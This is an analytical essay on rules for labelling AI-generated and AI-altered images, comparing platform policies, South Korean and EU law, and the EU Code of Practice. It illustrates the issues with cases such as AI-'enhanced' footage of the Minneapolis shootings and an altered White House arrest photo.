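YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content since March 2024. Its policy gave three examples: making a real person appear to say or do something they did not, altering footage of a real event or place, and generating a realistic scene that never happened. It exempted beauty filters, similar effects and clearly unrealistic content, such as a person riding a unicorn through a fantasy world. YouTube normally put the notice in the video's description, but put a more prominent one on the video itself for sensitive subjects such as health, news, elections and finance. Subject matter is a rough guide to whether viewers will rely on what they see. Under this rule, a fake interview with a health minister would get the prominent notice, but so would a generated shot of an anonymous nurse rubbing her eyes.

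TikTok requires creators to label AI-generated content that contains realistic images, audio or video. Its guidelines have also banned some realistic AI content even when it is labeled, including content that falsely shows a crisis event. Under these rules, the nurse needs only a label, but the Trishuli pictures, which show an invented flood in a real town, could have to come down because viewers might act on them before noticing a small label in the corner. To apply the ban, a moderator has to know whether the event happened, which is much harder than judging whether a picture looks like a photograph.

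South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, combines an origin test with a realism test. Article 31 requires companies that provide generative AI to indicate that its output is AI-generated. If the output is sound, an image or video that people would find hard to distinguish from reality, the company must tell users that it is AI-generated in a way they can clearly recognise. For artistic or creative work, the company may give this notice in a form that does not spoil the display or enjoyment of the work. This allowance resembles a lighter rule for illustrations, but it covers a fictional flood in a film more clearly than a generated picture of a nurse in a newspaper, because the newspaper picture is meant to accompany information. The duties fall on businesses that develop or offer AI, so Article 31 does not apply to a person who downloads a picture and passes it off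 as news. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

### What realism gets right

A platform can sort photorealistic images from cartoons by looking at the image alone, without reading the caption, knowing the language or checking whether the event shown took place. It can do this for millions of uploads a day, and the answer usually stays the same when someone reposts the picture elsewhere. Users can also apply the test to their own pictures without legal advice, at least in clear cases such as a watercolour fox or a lifelike portrait.

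Realistic pictures are also easier to misuse. A new caption was enough to turn the magazine's picture of a flooded high street into a false record, but the dinner-table drawing would be much harder to pass off as news. If magazines label photorealistic illustrations when they first publish them, some labels will still be there when the pictures reach viewers who never saw the original article.

A platform also has to establish that AI made the picture, and a realistic appearance doesn't prove it. As generators improve, more of their pictures fall under the rule, and fewer visible signs distinguish them from photographs. The platform then has to rely again on marks in the file and on users' honesty. KBY Technologies observes that the people most likely to fool others are the least likely to label their posts. The rule may therefore work best on illustrators and advertisers, who have an account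 to protect and little to gain from hiding their use of AI.

The standard is also unstable, because people's ability to spot AI pictures changes. Viewers who have learned to look for distorted hands will reject a picture that fooled them two years earlier, but a new style of image may fool them again. People also miss flaws on a small screen that they would notice on a large one. The word "reasonably" in Instagram's rule lets the company ignore the most credulous viewers, who may be the people a fraudster is targeting.

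### Photorealistic pictures that nobody offers as records

The generic nurse above a health column is illustrative, but not *openly* so if nothing beside the picture explains it. Some readers will assume she is the exhausted nurse in the column's opening anecdote. The newspaper could prevent this by printing "illustration" in large type across the top of the picture, or by generating a photorealistic image of a nurse asleep on a thermometer the size of a bed, which no reader would take for a real scene.

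Instagram's rule probably exempts the image of the nurse on the thermometer, because nobody could reasonably mistake the scene for a real photo. YouTube's unicorn example follows the same reasoning. A rule based only on photographic texture would require labels on both pictures. Drafters therefore need to decide whether "looks real" refers to how a picture is rendered or to the scene it shows.

The version with "illustration" printed across it is a harder case. It doesn't mislead readers, but neither of Instagram's exemptions concerns captions or credits, so the newspaper would still need to add the AI label when it posts the picture. *Instagram Cracks Down on Unlabeled AI Content* (Faisal, 2026), an article about the rule, ran under a cover picture credited as an "AI-generated illustration". That credit gives both the picture's origin and its purpose, while Instagram's standard label would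 give only its origin.

A stock photograph in the same place would need no label. Treating the two pictures differently makes sense if readers care whether the woman pictured exists, but it makes little sense if the aim is to stop them from thinking she is the nurse in the story, because either picture can cause that mistake.

One argument for labelling the generated nurse anyway is that the duty is a small burden on the newspaper, since Instagram promises not to reduce the reach of labelled posts. This is a reasonable defence of a rule that a platform has to apply without reading the page. It is a weaker defence of a law, because a breach could bring a penalty and a publisher can choose clearer words in print.

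### False maps, charts and sketches

Some of the most trusted records, such as official maps, do not look like photographs. Suppose that during a storm someone generates a flood map in a weather agency's colours, and it shows a road as safe where the water is rising. Drivers who follow it could die. Under Instagram's test, its maker could argue that the map needs no label because nobody would mistake it for a real photo. India's definition has a similar gap. The map may appear "authentic or true", but nobody would find it indistinguishable from an actual event.

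An invented bar chart of hospital deaths can mislead people just as a fake photograph can, and it may be more persuasive because readers assume that somebody counted the deaths. A fabricated courtroom sketch, such as one of the accused laughing at a witness, is especially hard to expose. Newspapers use sketches mainly where judges ban cameras, so there may be no photograph to compare it with.

Viewers do not discount these pictures for being drawn, because the genuine ones are drawn too. They recognise a type of picture they have come to trust, which is how Cohen and Meskin explained the use of bird illustrations as evidence. The storm map gains credibility by resembling official maps, just as the Trishuli pictures did by resembling news photographs.

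India's rules cover part of this category through their separate ban on false documents. The ministry lists forged certificates and official letters, which are drawn or printed and which people accept as proof. Certificates fit the definition awkwardly because they need not portray any person or event, but the ministry clearly means to cover them. A fake map issued in an agency's name might also qualify as a false document, though an unsigned chart with invented figures probably would not.

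A drafter could widen the realism test to cover any AI image that could pass for a genuine record of its kind, whether a photograph, a map or a court sketch. This would close the gap but make the test much harder to apply. Software can recognise that an image is a map, but almost every map looks like a genuine map, including one in a fantasy novel or a geography lesson. To tell the storm map from those, someone has to consider where it appeared, whose name was on it and who was likely to rely on it. The European Commission's guidelines likewise do not treat photorealism as decisive by itself.

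## Europe's test: would the audience be misled

The EU's AI Act leaves publishers to judge a picture's setting and audience. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deep fake must disclose that the content is artificial. Article 3(60) defines a deep fake as a picture, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered and that meets two conditions. It resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and someone would wrongly take it to be "authentic or truthful". Neither condition mentions photographs, so the duty can in principle apply to a false map or an invented courtroom sketch.

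The Commission's guidelines apply this definition to about two dozen examples. The text, in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), dates from 20 July 2026. It is not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. In a covering document, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission said it would formally adopt the guidelines once the translations were ready, and that they would apply only from then. Its web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now offers the guidelines in 23 languages and describes them as adopted. The page, last updated on 5 November, gives no separate adoption date and mentions no change to the July text.

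### Resemblance to something that exists

The Commission splits the definition into four criteria, and a picture is a deep fake only if it meets them all. The picture must resemble its subject "appreciably", which the Commission explains as a high level of similarity, though not necessarily an exact copy. Publishers should look at how far the picture reproduces the subject's distinctive features.

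The subject must also be an "existing" one, which the Commission reads as including anything that exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. An invented flooded town or an invented nurse therefore qualifies. The Commission justifies this reading by the duty's purpose of reducing deception, impersonation and fraud. An invented witness to an invented attack can deceive people as effectively as a copy of a real person can.

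The draft that the Commission published for comment in May 2026 was even broader. *Contribution to the European Commission’s consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, quotes it as covering anything that "can exist or could have existed in reality". Interface warned that publishers would have to label any hypothetically possible scene. The July text added the word "plausibly", which excludes only far-fetched scenes.

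The broad reading matters more for illustrations than for hoaxes. The Trishuli pictures carried the name of a real town, so they would meet even a narrow definition, but a newspaper's image of a generic nurse resembles no particular person. If the Court of Justice took "existing persons" to mean actual people, many photorealistic illustrations would not need a label. The court would have good reason to avoid that result, since a fabricated attack on an unnamed street, with invented victims, might not need one either.

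Scenes that could not happen fall outside the definition of a deep fake if they have no potential to mislead. The Commission mentions dragons, elephants driving cars and people flying without mechanical aids. It also lists a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower as an image that is not a deep fake, even though the tower exists and a generator could render the scene photorealistically. So "resembles" applies to the scene as well as the rendering, and the photorealistic nurse asleep on a giant thermometer would need no label in the EU.

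The subject must also be a person, object, place, entity or event, but this requirement excludes very little. Objects include buildings, artworks and consumer goods, entities include animals, and an event can be any realistic scene or situation. The false storm map shows a real place and the courtroom sketch shows real people, so both are arguably covered. An invented bar chart of hospital deaths fits less easily, because it depicts only numbers.

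### Appearing authentic or truthful

Most disputes about illustrations will be about the fourth criterion, whether the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission defines content as authentic if it is "genuinely what it purports to be" in its source or the way it was made, including whether real people took part. Content is truthful if what it represents is factually correct. Because the Act joins the two terms with "or", a false appearance of either is enough.

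The collision image that ten witnesses approved may match everything they remember, but it falsely appears authentic if viewers take it for a photograph. A generated picture with an intact signature can be authentic in C2PA's narrower sense and still falsely appear authentic under the EU's definition.

Publishers have to judge the picture as a whole. The Commission tells them to consider how closely it resembles its subject, the message it may convey, the setting in which people will see it, who those people are likely to be, and what they expect. A highly photorealistic picture is more likely to count as a deep fake, but photorealism alone is not decisive. A cinema audience, for example, does not expect background scenery to be real, so generated scenery is unlikely to mislead it.

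The test does not depend on the publisher's intention. An editor who generates a picture to fill a space, believing that nobody could mistake it for a photograph, has still published a deep fake if it would mislead readers. Under a rule like this, James Gaines could not have defended *Time*'s Simpson cover by saying the magazine had meant no harm, and his admission that readers could not immediately see it was a photo illustration would have mattered a great deal.

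The Commission also asks publishers to consider viewers who are easier to fool. A company deciding whether people will realise they are talking to a chatbot may assume an average person who is reasonably well informed and observant, but the Commission rejects that standard for deep fakes. If children, elderly people or others with little knowledge of AI are likely to see a picture, misleading them may be enough to meet the test, whereas Instagram's rule can ignore such viewers.

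However, the Commission limits the audience to people the publisher can reasonably foresee, given the channels it uses. A company that puts a picture in its staff newsletter need not assume that the general public will see it. Likewise, the magazine that printed a picture of a flooded high street above an essay on insurance is not responsible for people a hoaxer later fools with the same file.

This limit does little to help a newspaper with an open website and several social media accounts, since almost anybody is a foreseeable reader. Regular subscribers may know that the picture above an opinion column is usually decorative, but someone who sees it in a feed with only half the headline showing probably does not.

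### The Commission's examples

On the Commission's list, an AI-generated cartoon of an existing picture of a historical event is not a deep fake. The cartoon may get parts of the event wrong, but people do not look at cartoons to find out exactly what happened. The dinner-table drawing is an easier case because it does not refer to a real event. This reasoning does not cover every drawing, since readers associate the style of a courtroom sketch with eyewitness records and a fabricated one could mislead them.

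Two of the Commission's examples from factual television nearly contradict each other. In one, a science presenter walks across a mountainous region while an AI-manipulated animation behind her shows how the glaciers shrank from their historical to their current levels. The Commission does not count this as a deep fake, yet it lists inauthentic or untruthful scenes in documentaries among the things likely to mislead an audience. It does not explain the difference, but the likely reason is that viewers can recognize the animation as an illustration, since it compresses many years into seconds while the presenter explains it. A generated scene of villagers fleeing an ice fall, placed among real interviews, would look like footage of the event.

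In advertising, an AI picture that makes a product look better than it does in real life is a deep fake if it can mislead buyers. An advertisement showing a real car on a generated mountain road is not a deep fake, provided it does not mislead people about the car. Buyers rely on the picture to find out what the car looks like, and few care whether the road exists. In effect, the Commission treats the car as a record and the road as an illustration within a single image.

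The same reasoning applies to small edits. The Commission lists lighting adjustments, colour correction and removing a passer-by from the background as changes that may matter too little to create a deep fake. But it warns that substantial AI editing of background details in journalistic images, beyond standard editorial practice, may change how people judge the images. For example, removing several people from a picture of a protest makes the crowd look smaller, and its size may be the news, whereas removing a passer-by from a picture of a new library probably changes nothing important.

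The Associated Press would forbid both edits, so its rules for photographers are stricter than the EU's rules for publishers. The Act is also stricter with the maker of the editing tool than with its user. Removing an object goes beyond the "standard editing" that Article 50(2) exempts, so the library picture could carry a hidden mark of AI editing without needing a visible label.

### The lighter duty for artistic works

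Article 50(4) sets a lighter disclosure duty for deep fakes that form part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work or programme". The publisher must still disclose that the AI content exists, but may do so in an appropriate way that does not spoil the work. Most openly illustrative pictures need no disclosure, because they do not falsely appear authentic and so are not deep fakes.

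A picture can be evidently fictional and still falsely appear authentic, as the Commission's film examples show. A cinema audience knows that the story is invented, but it may still believe that the actor on the screen gave the performance. That belief is false if the studio used AI to make him look thirty years younger or to recreate an actor who has died.

The Commission defines artistic, creative and fictional works broadly. Artistic works are made for the purpose of art, and fictional works have an imaginary but lifelike setting. Creative works need only involve creative choices, unless functional or technical considerations mainly drove them. Almost any magazine illustration would count as creative under that definition.

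The word "evidently" narrows this considerably. The people who see the picture must be able to tell what kind of work it is, and the Commission excludes content whose nature may be unclear to them. It gives three things to look at:

- whether the picture has a style typical of its kind, such as the exaggeration of satire;
- whether people associate the place where it appears with art, satire or fiction;
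- what the audience expects there, as in a film or a game.

Content that is purely informative or commercial, and recognisable as such, does not qualify as evidently creative or fictional. The Commission gives news reporting as its example. Advertisements and documentaries may qualify in some cases. Where a deep fake is both informative and creative, "the informative character should always prevail", and the publisher must use an ordinary label.

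A picture that puts a real politician in an absurd scene to mock a policy qualifies for the lighter duty. An AI picture that implies celebrities did something they never did doesn't qualify if it has no satirical or fictional purpose. A realistic AI video of Holocaust scenes on a public social media platform doesn't qualify either, because viewers scrolling past would have little reason to distinguish it from archive film, even if its maker regards it as historical drama.

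### A photorealistic picture above a news article

None of the Commission's examples is an illustration above a news article, so a newspaper must decide for itself whether to label an AI-generated image of a nurse above its health column. The image closely resembles a human being and shows a person who could plausibly exist, so the only remaining question is whether it would falsely appear authentic.

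A regulator could argue that readers expect photographs on a news site to come from cameras. Even readers who understand that the woman has nothing to do with the column will probably assume that she exists and posed for the picture, as a stock photo model would have. That belief is false, and it concerns authenticity in the Commission's sense.

The newspaper could reply that readers of health and opinion pages are used to decorative pictures, and that the column does not ask them to believe anything about this woman. The car advertisement gives this argument some support, because the Commission did not mind that viewers might think the generated road was real. But that road was only the setting for a real car, whereas the invented woman is the main subject of the newspaper's picture. The regulator has the better argument when nothing beside the picture explains it.

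A caption could change the answer, because context counts. If the newspaper prints "AI-generated illustration" in plain view beside the picture of the nurse, readers may not take her for a real person, and the picture may not be a deep fake. But the newspaper would then already have disclosed roughly what the duty requires. Printing only "illustration" is riskier, because readers might take the picture for an ordinary stock photograph and the newspaper would not have disclosed the use of AI.

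The newspaper probably could not claim the lighter duty for creative works. The picture involved creative choices, but its style gives no hint of invention, and people do not go to a news site for fiction. The rule that the informative character prevails also seems to count against the newspaper. The newspaper's best reply is that the rule concerns a *deep fake* with several characters, whereas here the picture only decorates an informative column. The Commission has not stated whether a publisher should judge the picture alone or together with the article, but its emphasis on context and its exclusion of anything ambiguous make the second, stricter answer more likely.

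The most natural reading is that a photorealistic AI illustration on a news page needs an ordinary label unless readers can already tell what it is. This will remain unsettled until a regulator or the Court of Justice decides a similar case.

The Act exempts some AI-written text from disclosure but has no equivalent exemption for images. Publishers must disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission expects the reviewer to check at least the facts, not just the grammar. An editor could check an AI-written column on hospital staffing, publish it without a label, and still have to label the AI-generated picture of a nurse above it.

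Publishers also do not have to label deep fakes they generated before 2 August 2026, although the Commission encourages them to.

### The Code of Practice and its icons

The guidelines explain which pictures need a label, and the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains what the label should look like. The Code has one part for companies that provide AI tools and another for those that publish deep fakes. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have since judged the Code adequate, so publishers who sign it can show that they meet their labeling duty by following its terms. Signing is voluntary, but publishers who do not sign have to justify their own methods, and the Commission warns that they may face more requests for information.

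The main element of any label under the Code is the abbreviation "AI" in capital letters. Where national law requires the local language, the publisher may translate it. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, has already produced *A set of icons in the Slovenian language for labelling content*. The Code comes with three free icons. The basic icon has only the letters, another adds "generated" for content that AI made entirely, and the third adds "modified" for content that AI partly changed. In user tests across several member states, designs with a clear text label did significantly better on noticeability and clarity.

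The law firm Philip Lee gives two examples of modified content. In one, AI has replaced someone's face in a genuine photograph with a politician's. In the other, AI has added furniture to photographs of an empty flat. Both get the same icon, although the face swap is a serious deception and the furniture may simply help a buyer imagine living there. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage publishers to add further information about what AI changed, for instance that it altered a face.

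Illustrators may find the basic icon more useful, because a publisher can combine it with its own words. The Code does not appear to prevent a newspaper from printing "AI illustration" beside the nurse, which would tell readers how and why it made the picture. The CADE Project's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* explains that using an official icon does not by itself prove compliance with the law.

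For ordinary deep fakes, the label has to be on the picture or appear to be on it, for example in the top right corner. People should recognise it at once, without clicking anything. Time's credit on the contents page would have failed this requirement, as would an AI notice that Instagram shows only in a post's description. In a video, the label should appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, since people may join late or share a short clip. Publishers who sign are also encouraged to work with platforms so that the label stays with the picture when it is shared.

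Bontcheva and colleagues relax the placement rules for pictures that stay inside an organisation. If a hospital uses the generated picture of a nurse only in staff training, it may put the notice in the training software or the room, as long as employees see the notice before the picture.

For evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, the publisher uses the same kind of icon but has more choice about where to put it. It can go beside the frame on a website, on a gallery's exhibition leaflet or entrance ticket, or on the packaging of a film on disc. People must still be able to notice it without special effort, and no later than when they first see the deep fake. The Code also mentions end credits as a possible place, which is hard to reconcile with that deadline.

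For a still picture on a website, the choice between the ordinary and the lighter duty mostly decides whether the icon goes on the image or next to it. This matters to illustrators who do not want letters across their work. It matters less to readers, at least until someone saves the picture without the icon.

### The same label for harmless and misleading pictures

Under the EU rules, the duty to label a picture depends on whether it would mislead, but the label shows only that AI made or changed it. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge in the Code that the disclosure is not meant to inform people about the "trustworthiness of the content". Like Instagram's label, the EU icon would look the same on the generated nurse and on a fake news picture.

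Interface criticised this result in its response to the draft, pointing out that harmless content gets the same label as a potentially misleading deep fake and that the label does not show whether content is accurate, deceptive or manipulative. It asked the Commission to acknowledge the limits of disclosure in the guidelines and to update them as research on persuasion develops. Interface also proposed the label "altered by AI", which would suit an edited photograph but would wrongly suggest that the image of the nurse began as a photograph of a real person.

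In eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, defends the labels by saying that "Europeans have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read. Taken literally, that right would require a visible label on the dinner-table drawing too, which the Act does not require. The guidelines justify the labels more narrowly, as a way to prevent deception, which fits the definition of a deep fake much better.

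Some of Vandendaele's Dutch interviewees feared that a label would damage trust. Under the Act, a newspaper can avoid the label by choosing a drawing, a cartoon or an impossible scene, but not if it prefers a lifelike picture of a patient or a victim of domestic violence so as not to expose a real one.

The penalties give publishers a reason to label more than they must. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Anyone can complain to a national authority. Because the definition requires case-by-case judgement about the most easily misled part of the audience, a cautious lawyer will tend to advise a label whenever there is doubt. Readers would then see the icon on many pictures that are unlikely to mislead them.

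Companies have nevertheless signed the Code. By 18 November 2026, the European Commission had listed 266 signatories, 219 of them for the part on labelling. They included Lufthansa, the picture agency Getty Images and the Lithuanian news sites 15min and Delfi. Their signatures are weak evidence that they agree with the rule, since the duty binds them whether or not they sign, and signing makes supervision more predictable.

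## Images that are hard to place as record or illustration

Any rule that treats records and illustrations differently requires someone to decide which one a picture is. That is difficult when a camera recorded part of the picture and an AI model generated the rest, or when people share an illustration without the explanation that originally identified it as one.

Several of the mixed pictures came from Minneapolis, where federal immigration agents shot and killed Renee Good on 7 January 2026 and Alex Pretti on 24 January. Bystanders filmed both shootings, and other people then ran the footage through AI tools to make it clearer. In CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026), Giancarlo Fiorella, research director at Bellingcat, says these tools played a significant role in spreading misinformation about the shootings.

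### Why an upscaler invents detail

An upscaler is a program that turns a small or blurry picture into a larger, sharper one. Suppose a phone has saved space by averaging every block of four pixels into one, and one resulting pixel has a brightness of 100. The original four might all have been 100, as in a patch of plain cloth, or they might have been 0, 0, 200 and 200, as along the edge of a dark object. Both sets average 100, so the small picture would be the same either way, and the four pixels the upscaler puts back are only a guess.

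An upscaler guesses missing detail from the surrounding pixels and its training images. *Hallucination Score* (2025), a paper on measuring invented detail, explains that older programs learned to keep their average error per pixel low, so they blended all the possibilities into a blurry image. Generative upscalers pick one possibility and draw it sharply. The result usually looks much better, but it can change the words on a sign or turn a face into somebody else's, without the blur that would show viewers that information is missing.

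A better model would not remove the problem. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, trace it to the task itself. They start from the set of all realistic scenes that could have produced a given blurry image. Suppose this set contains two scenes, A and B, which differ by a distance d, and a program answers with a single picture Z. Then

distance(A, Z) + distance(Z, B) ≥ d,

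so Z must be at least d/2 away from one of the two scenes. If a blurry frame fits both a man holding a phone and a man holding a gun, no program can be right about both.

Iagaru and colleagues also prove that if a program's pictures are realistic and consistent with the blurry input, it cannot add a false detail larger than a certain size. They can estimate that size without seeing the true scene. But they show that small false details are unavoidable for programs that give nearly the same answer every time. A hand in a distant phone video may cover only a few pixels, so a detail that is small in this mathematical sense can still determine what people believe about a killing.

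A sharper picture can also be worse evidence, even though it looks better. In a study of AI-accelerated brain scans that Iagaru and colleagues cite, image quality was unchanged or better in 95.7% of the AI-processed sequences, yet 84.8% contained new artefacts. Some of these could have been mistaken for signs of disease, but other scans of the same patients showed that there were no lesions. News reporters can similarly compare an enhanced frame with footage from another angle.

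Automatic quality scores are a poor safeguard because many of them give sharp images high marks whether or not the detail is true. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an AI model to check whether the sharp original supports the details in an upscaled picture. *Hallucination Score* also relies on the original. These methods are useful for testing upscalers in a laboratory, but they can't check images from a shooting, which people upscale because they have no sharp original.

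The two papers' aims also differ, which matters for news. Under *Hallucination Score*'s definition, an invented texture that no viewer would notice as out of place counts as little or no hallucination. That is sensible for holiday photographs, but in evidence, the invented details that nobody notices do the most harm because viewers have no reason to check them.

### The enhanced frame of Alex Pretti

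The most widely shared enhanced picture of Pretti's death came from a dark, blurry frame about a minute into a bystander's video. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, overlaid the two versions for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. In the enhanced version, the agent kneeling beside Pretti has no head or hands. Another agent's hand, sharp enough to show a wedding band, appears where his head should be. A boot has become a chunk of ice, and a pile of metal objects lies under one of the agents.

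Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, found Google's SynthID watermark in the picture. The watermark showed that a Google tool had made or edited the picture, but not which parts the camera had recorded. The street, the agents and Pretti's position came from the video, but the wedding band did not. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the picture to the Minnesota Star Tribune as something real combined with hallucinated elements (*AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo*, 2026).

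People used the picture to support opposite claims. Some saw a gun in Pretti's hand, which would have supported officials who said he had threatened the agents. Verified footage showed that he was holding a phone and that an agent had already taken his gun from its holster before the shooting. Others saw an agent pointing a gun at the head of a helpless man. Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois displayed the picture on the Senate floor while condemning the killing, and introduced it as "a photo of that scene", according to the transcript in Grabien's *Dem Sen. Durbin Used a Fake, AI Generated Image*.

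Durbin's office admitted the mistake the next day. AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) quotes a statement from his spokesperson saying that staff had not realised the image "had been slightly edited". "Slightly" is fair as a description of the composition but badly wrong about the detail, since the tool had redrawn the whole scene. The staff had good reason to look closely at a picture they were about to enlarge, but they did not notice that a man in it had no head.

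Farid pointed out that correcting such a picture is awkward. Someone who tells a friend that the image is fake may seem to be defending the agents, because the killing it shows did happen. The word "fake" wrongly suggests that the event never took place, while "edited" understates the changes to the details. Printing the original frame beside the enhanced one, as Thompson did, would have been more accurate because viewers could have seen how little the camera had caught.

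Calling AI-altered footage "enhanced" makes it more misleading, because the word suggests that the tool only brought out detail already there. On 28 January a Facebook page posted what its caption called an "AI enhanced video" of an agent running with Pretti's gun, which appears to go off in his hand. Lead Stories' *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand* (2026) compared the video with the original footage and found that the muzzle flash, smoke and sparks were all new. The caption disclosed the use of AI but still misled viewers, because it implied that the gunshot was already in the original footage.

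Existing rules do not handle upscaling well. The European Commission treats rescaling as a standard edit that a tool need not mark, but treats inserting objects as more than a standard edit. A generative upscaler can insert objects while rescaling, even when the user asked only for rescaling. C2PA's optional record of the altered region would not help much, because the region would be the entire frame. Simple brightening differs because it changes the values of pixels that the camera recorded and does not add objects.

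### Guessed faces and improved ones

A tool asked to remove a mask from a photographed face has to invent the covered part, while an upscaler sharpening a blurry face has at least some pixels to work from. After an ICE agent shot Renee Good, users on X asked Grok, the chatbot built into the site, to "unmask" him. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the face Grok invented spread that evening, together with a man's name whose source nobody could identify.

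The name belonged to at least two men who had nothing to do with the shooting. One owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and woke to angry messages all over his Facebook page. He told Tuquero (2026) in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* that he had never been to Minnesota. Another was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Reporters later identified the agent as a different man, whose face did not match the picture.

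The picture was not the only cause of the abuse, because the name came from elsewhere. But it encouraged people to think that somebody had seen the agent's face, which made any name attached to it more believable. On the causal account, the lower half of the face in the picture carried no information about the man, because it would have looked much the same if someone else of similar build had worn the mask.

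A second AI-altered picture of Pretti was based on a photograph that did not need enhancing, his portrait in scrubs before an American flag from the veterans' hospital where he worked. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026) compares the portrait with the altered version, which changed his features and broadened his shoulders. The cable channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, showed the altered version during a report on his death. The channel told the fact-checking site Snopes that it had taken the picture from the internet without realising it had been edited.

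After viewers noticed, MS NOW re-edited the segment on YouTube and added a note that it had used an "AI-enhanced image", Fox News reported. By then, the podcaster Joe Rogan had accused the channel of making Pretti look handsome to win sympathy for him. TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Mocks AI-Altered Alex Pretti Image Accidentally Aired by MS NOW* corrected him, citing a person who said that the channel had not made the picture and that its origin was unclear.

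MS NOW's portrait misled viewers about what the dead man had looked like, which is what a news portrait is meant to show, but nobody misunderstood the event because of it. Readers who saw it as an attempt to win sympathy objected in much the same way as critics of the O.J. Simpson cover, except that those critics thought the image made its subject look worse. MS NOW also could not say where its picture of the victim came from, which a channel reporting a death has to be able to do.

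### The White House's picture of an arrest

On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had interrupted a church service in St Paul. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of an agent leading Levy Armstrong away, in which Levy Armstrong's expression was neutral. About half an hour later the White House posted what looked like the same photograph, except that she was sobbing. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* reports that Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered version.

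The White House captioned its fake photo of Minnesota activist Nekima Levy Armstrong as an announcement, beginning "Arrested far-left agitator Nekima Levy Armstrong" (quoted in Brook and Raza, 2026, *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*). According to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*, the picture was highly realistic and had no watermark or notice. When reporters asked about it, the White House referred them to a post by its spokesman Kaelan Dorr, who wrote that "the memes will continue".

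Calling the picture a meme amounts to claiming that it was an illustration. The claim has some basis, since the White House had posted many cartoonish AI pictures before and its regular followers knew that. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant quoted in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026), thought that people who spend a lot of time online would recognise the picture as a meme at once, but that their grandparents might not. He saw some advantage in that, since it would get families talking about the picture.

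That concession undermines the defence, because an official government account speaks to the whole public, including grandparents. An absurd scene would have warned viewers, but the arrest, the agent and the woman were all real, so even people who knew the account's habits could not have told from the picture which part was the joke. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Huamani that the picture's purpose seemed "much more ambiguous" than that of the earlier cartoons, and that the word "meme" was presumably meant to shield the White House from criticism.

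Under the EU's test, the picture would be hard to defend as evidently satirical because it has no visible exaggeration and accompanies a factual statement about a named person.

The picture also shows that an altered record is much easier to expose when the original is available. In *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), The Intercept reports running the White House version through Google's SynthID checker, which first indicated that Google's AI tools had altered it. A later test labeled the picture authentic, and Google could not explain the difference. The inconsistency barely mattered, because anyone could compare the picture with Noem's photograph online. Levy Armstrong's husband had also filmed the arrest, and she does not appear to cry at any point in his video, which runs for more than seven minutes. In the video, an agent who is filming her promises that the recording will not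 go on Twitter and says, "We don't want to create a false narrative."

A court released Levy Armstrong the day after her arrest. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, said the picture had prejudiced potential jurors. Two defence lawyers outside the case disagreed about how much the picture would matter. Jeffrey Lichtman thought some people might read her apparent fear as guilt, and he would have used the picture to argue that the prosecution was political. Ron Kuby did not expect a judge to impose a serious penalty.

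By the end of January, the post on X carried a notice explaining that the alteration made Levy Armstrong appear to be in distress. The notice is much more useful than an "AI info" label because it identifies the false part of the picture, and it would be just as accurate if somebody had painted the tears by hand. But whoever wrote it had to know what the real photograph looked like, so an automatic system reading the marks in the file could not have written it.

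### Pictures made from testimony

Some AI images depict things nobody could have photographed. *Exhibit A-i: The Refugee Account* uses AI to illustrate the experiences of people held in Australia's offshore detention centres, where they could not document conditions. *Synthetic Memories*, a project in Barcelona, turns interviews into pictures of what people remember. Martinez, Caramiaux and Fdili Alaoui (2025) discuss both projects in *Generative AI in Documentary Photography*.

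An AI-generated picture based on a witness's account can record what the witness remembers without recording the place itself. A former detainee could look at a generated dormitory and confirm the crowding, the heat and the position of the door, but she probably could not vouch for the pattern on a blanket or the faces in the other beds. If the caption attributes the picture to her account, viewers can judge it as they would judge her words. A caption reading only "AI-generated" omits the witness, who is the reason to take the picture seriously.

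Martinez and colleagues interviewed six established documentary photographers about using image generators this way. The photographers doubted that generated pictures could replace photographs in representing lived experience. They were more interested in letting members of a community make pictures of their own lives, which might reduce the influence of an outside photographer's point of view. Six people cannot represent a profession, but their distinction is useful because it depends on who vouches for the picture.

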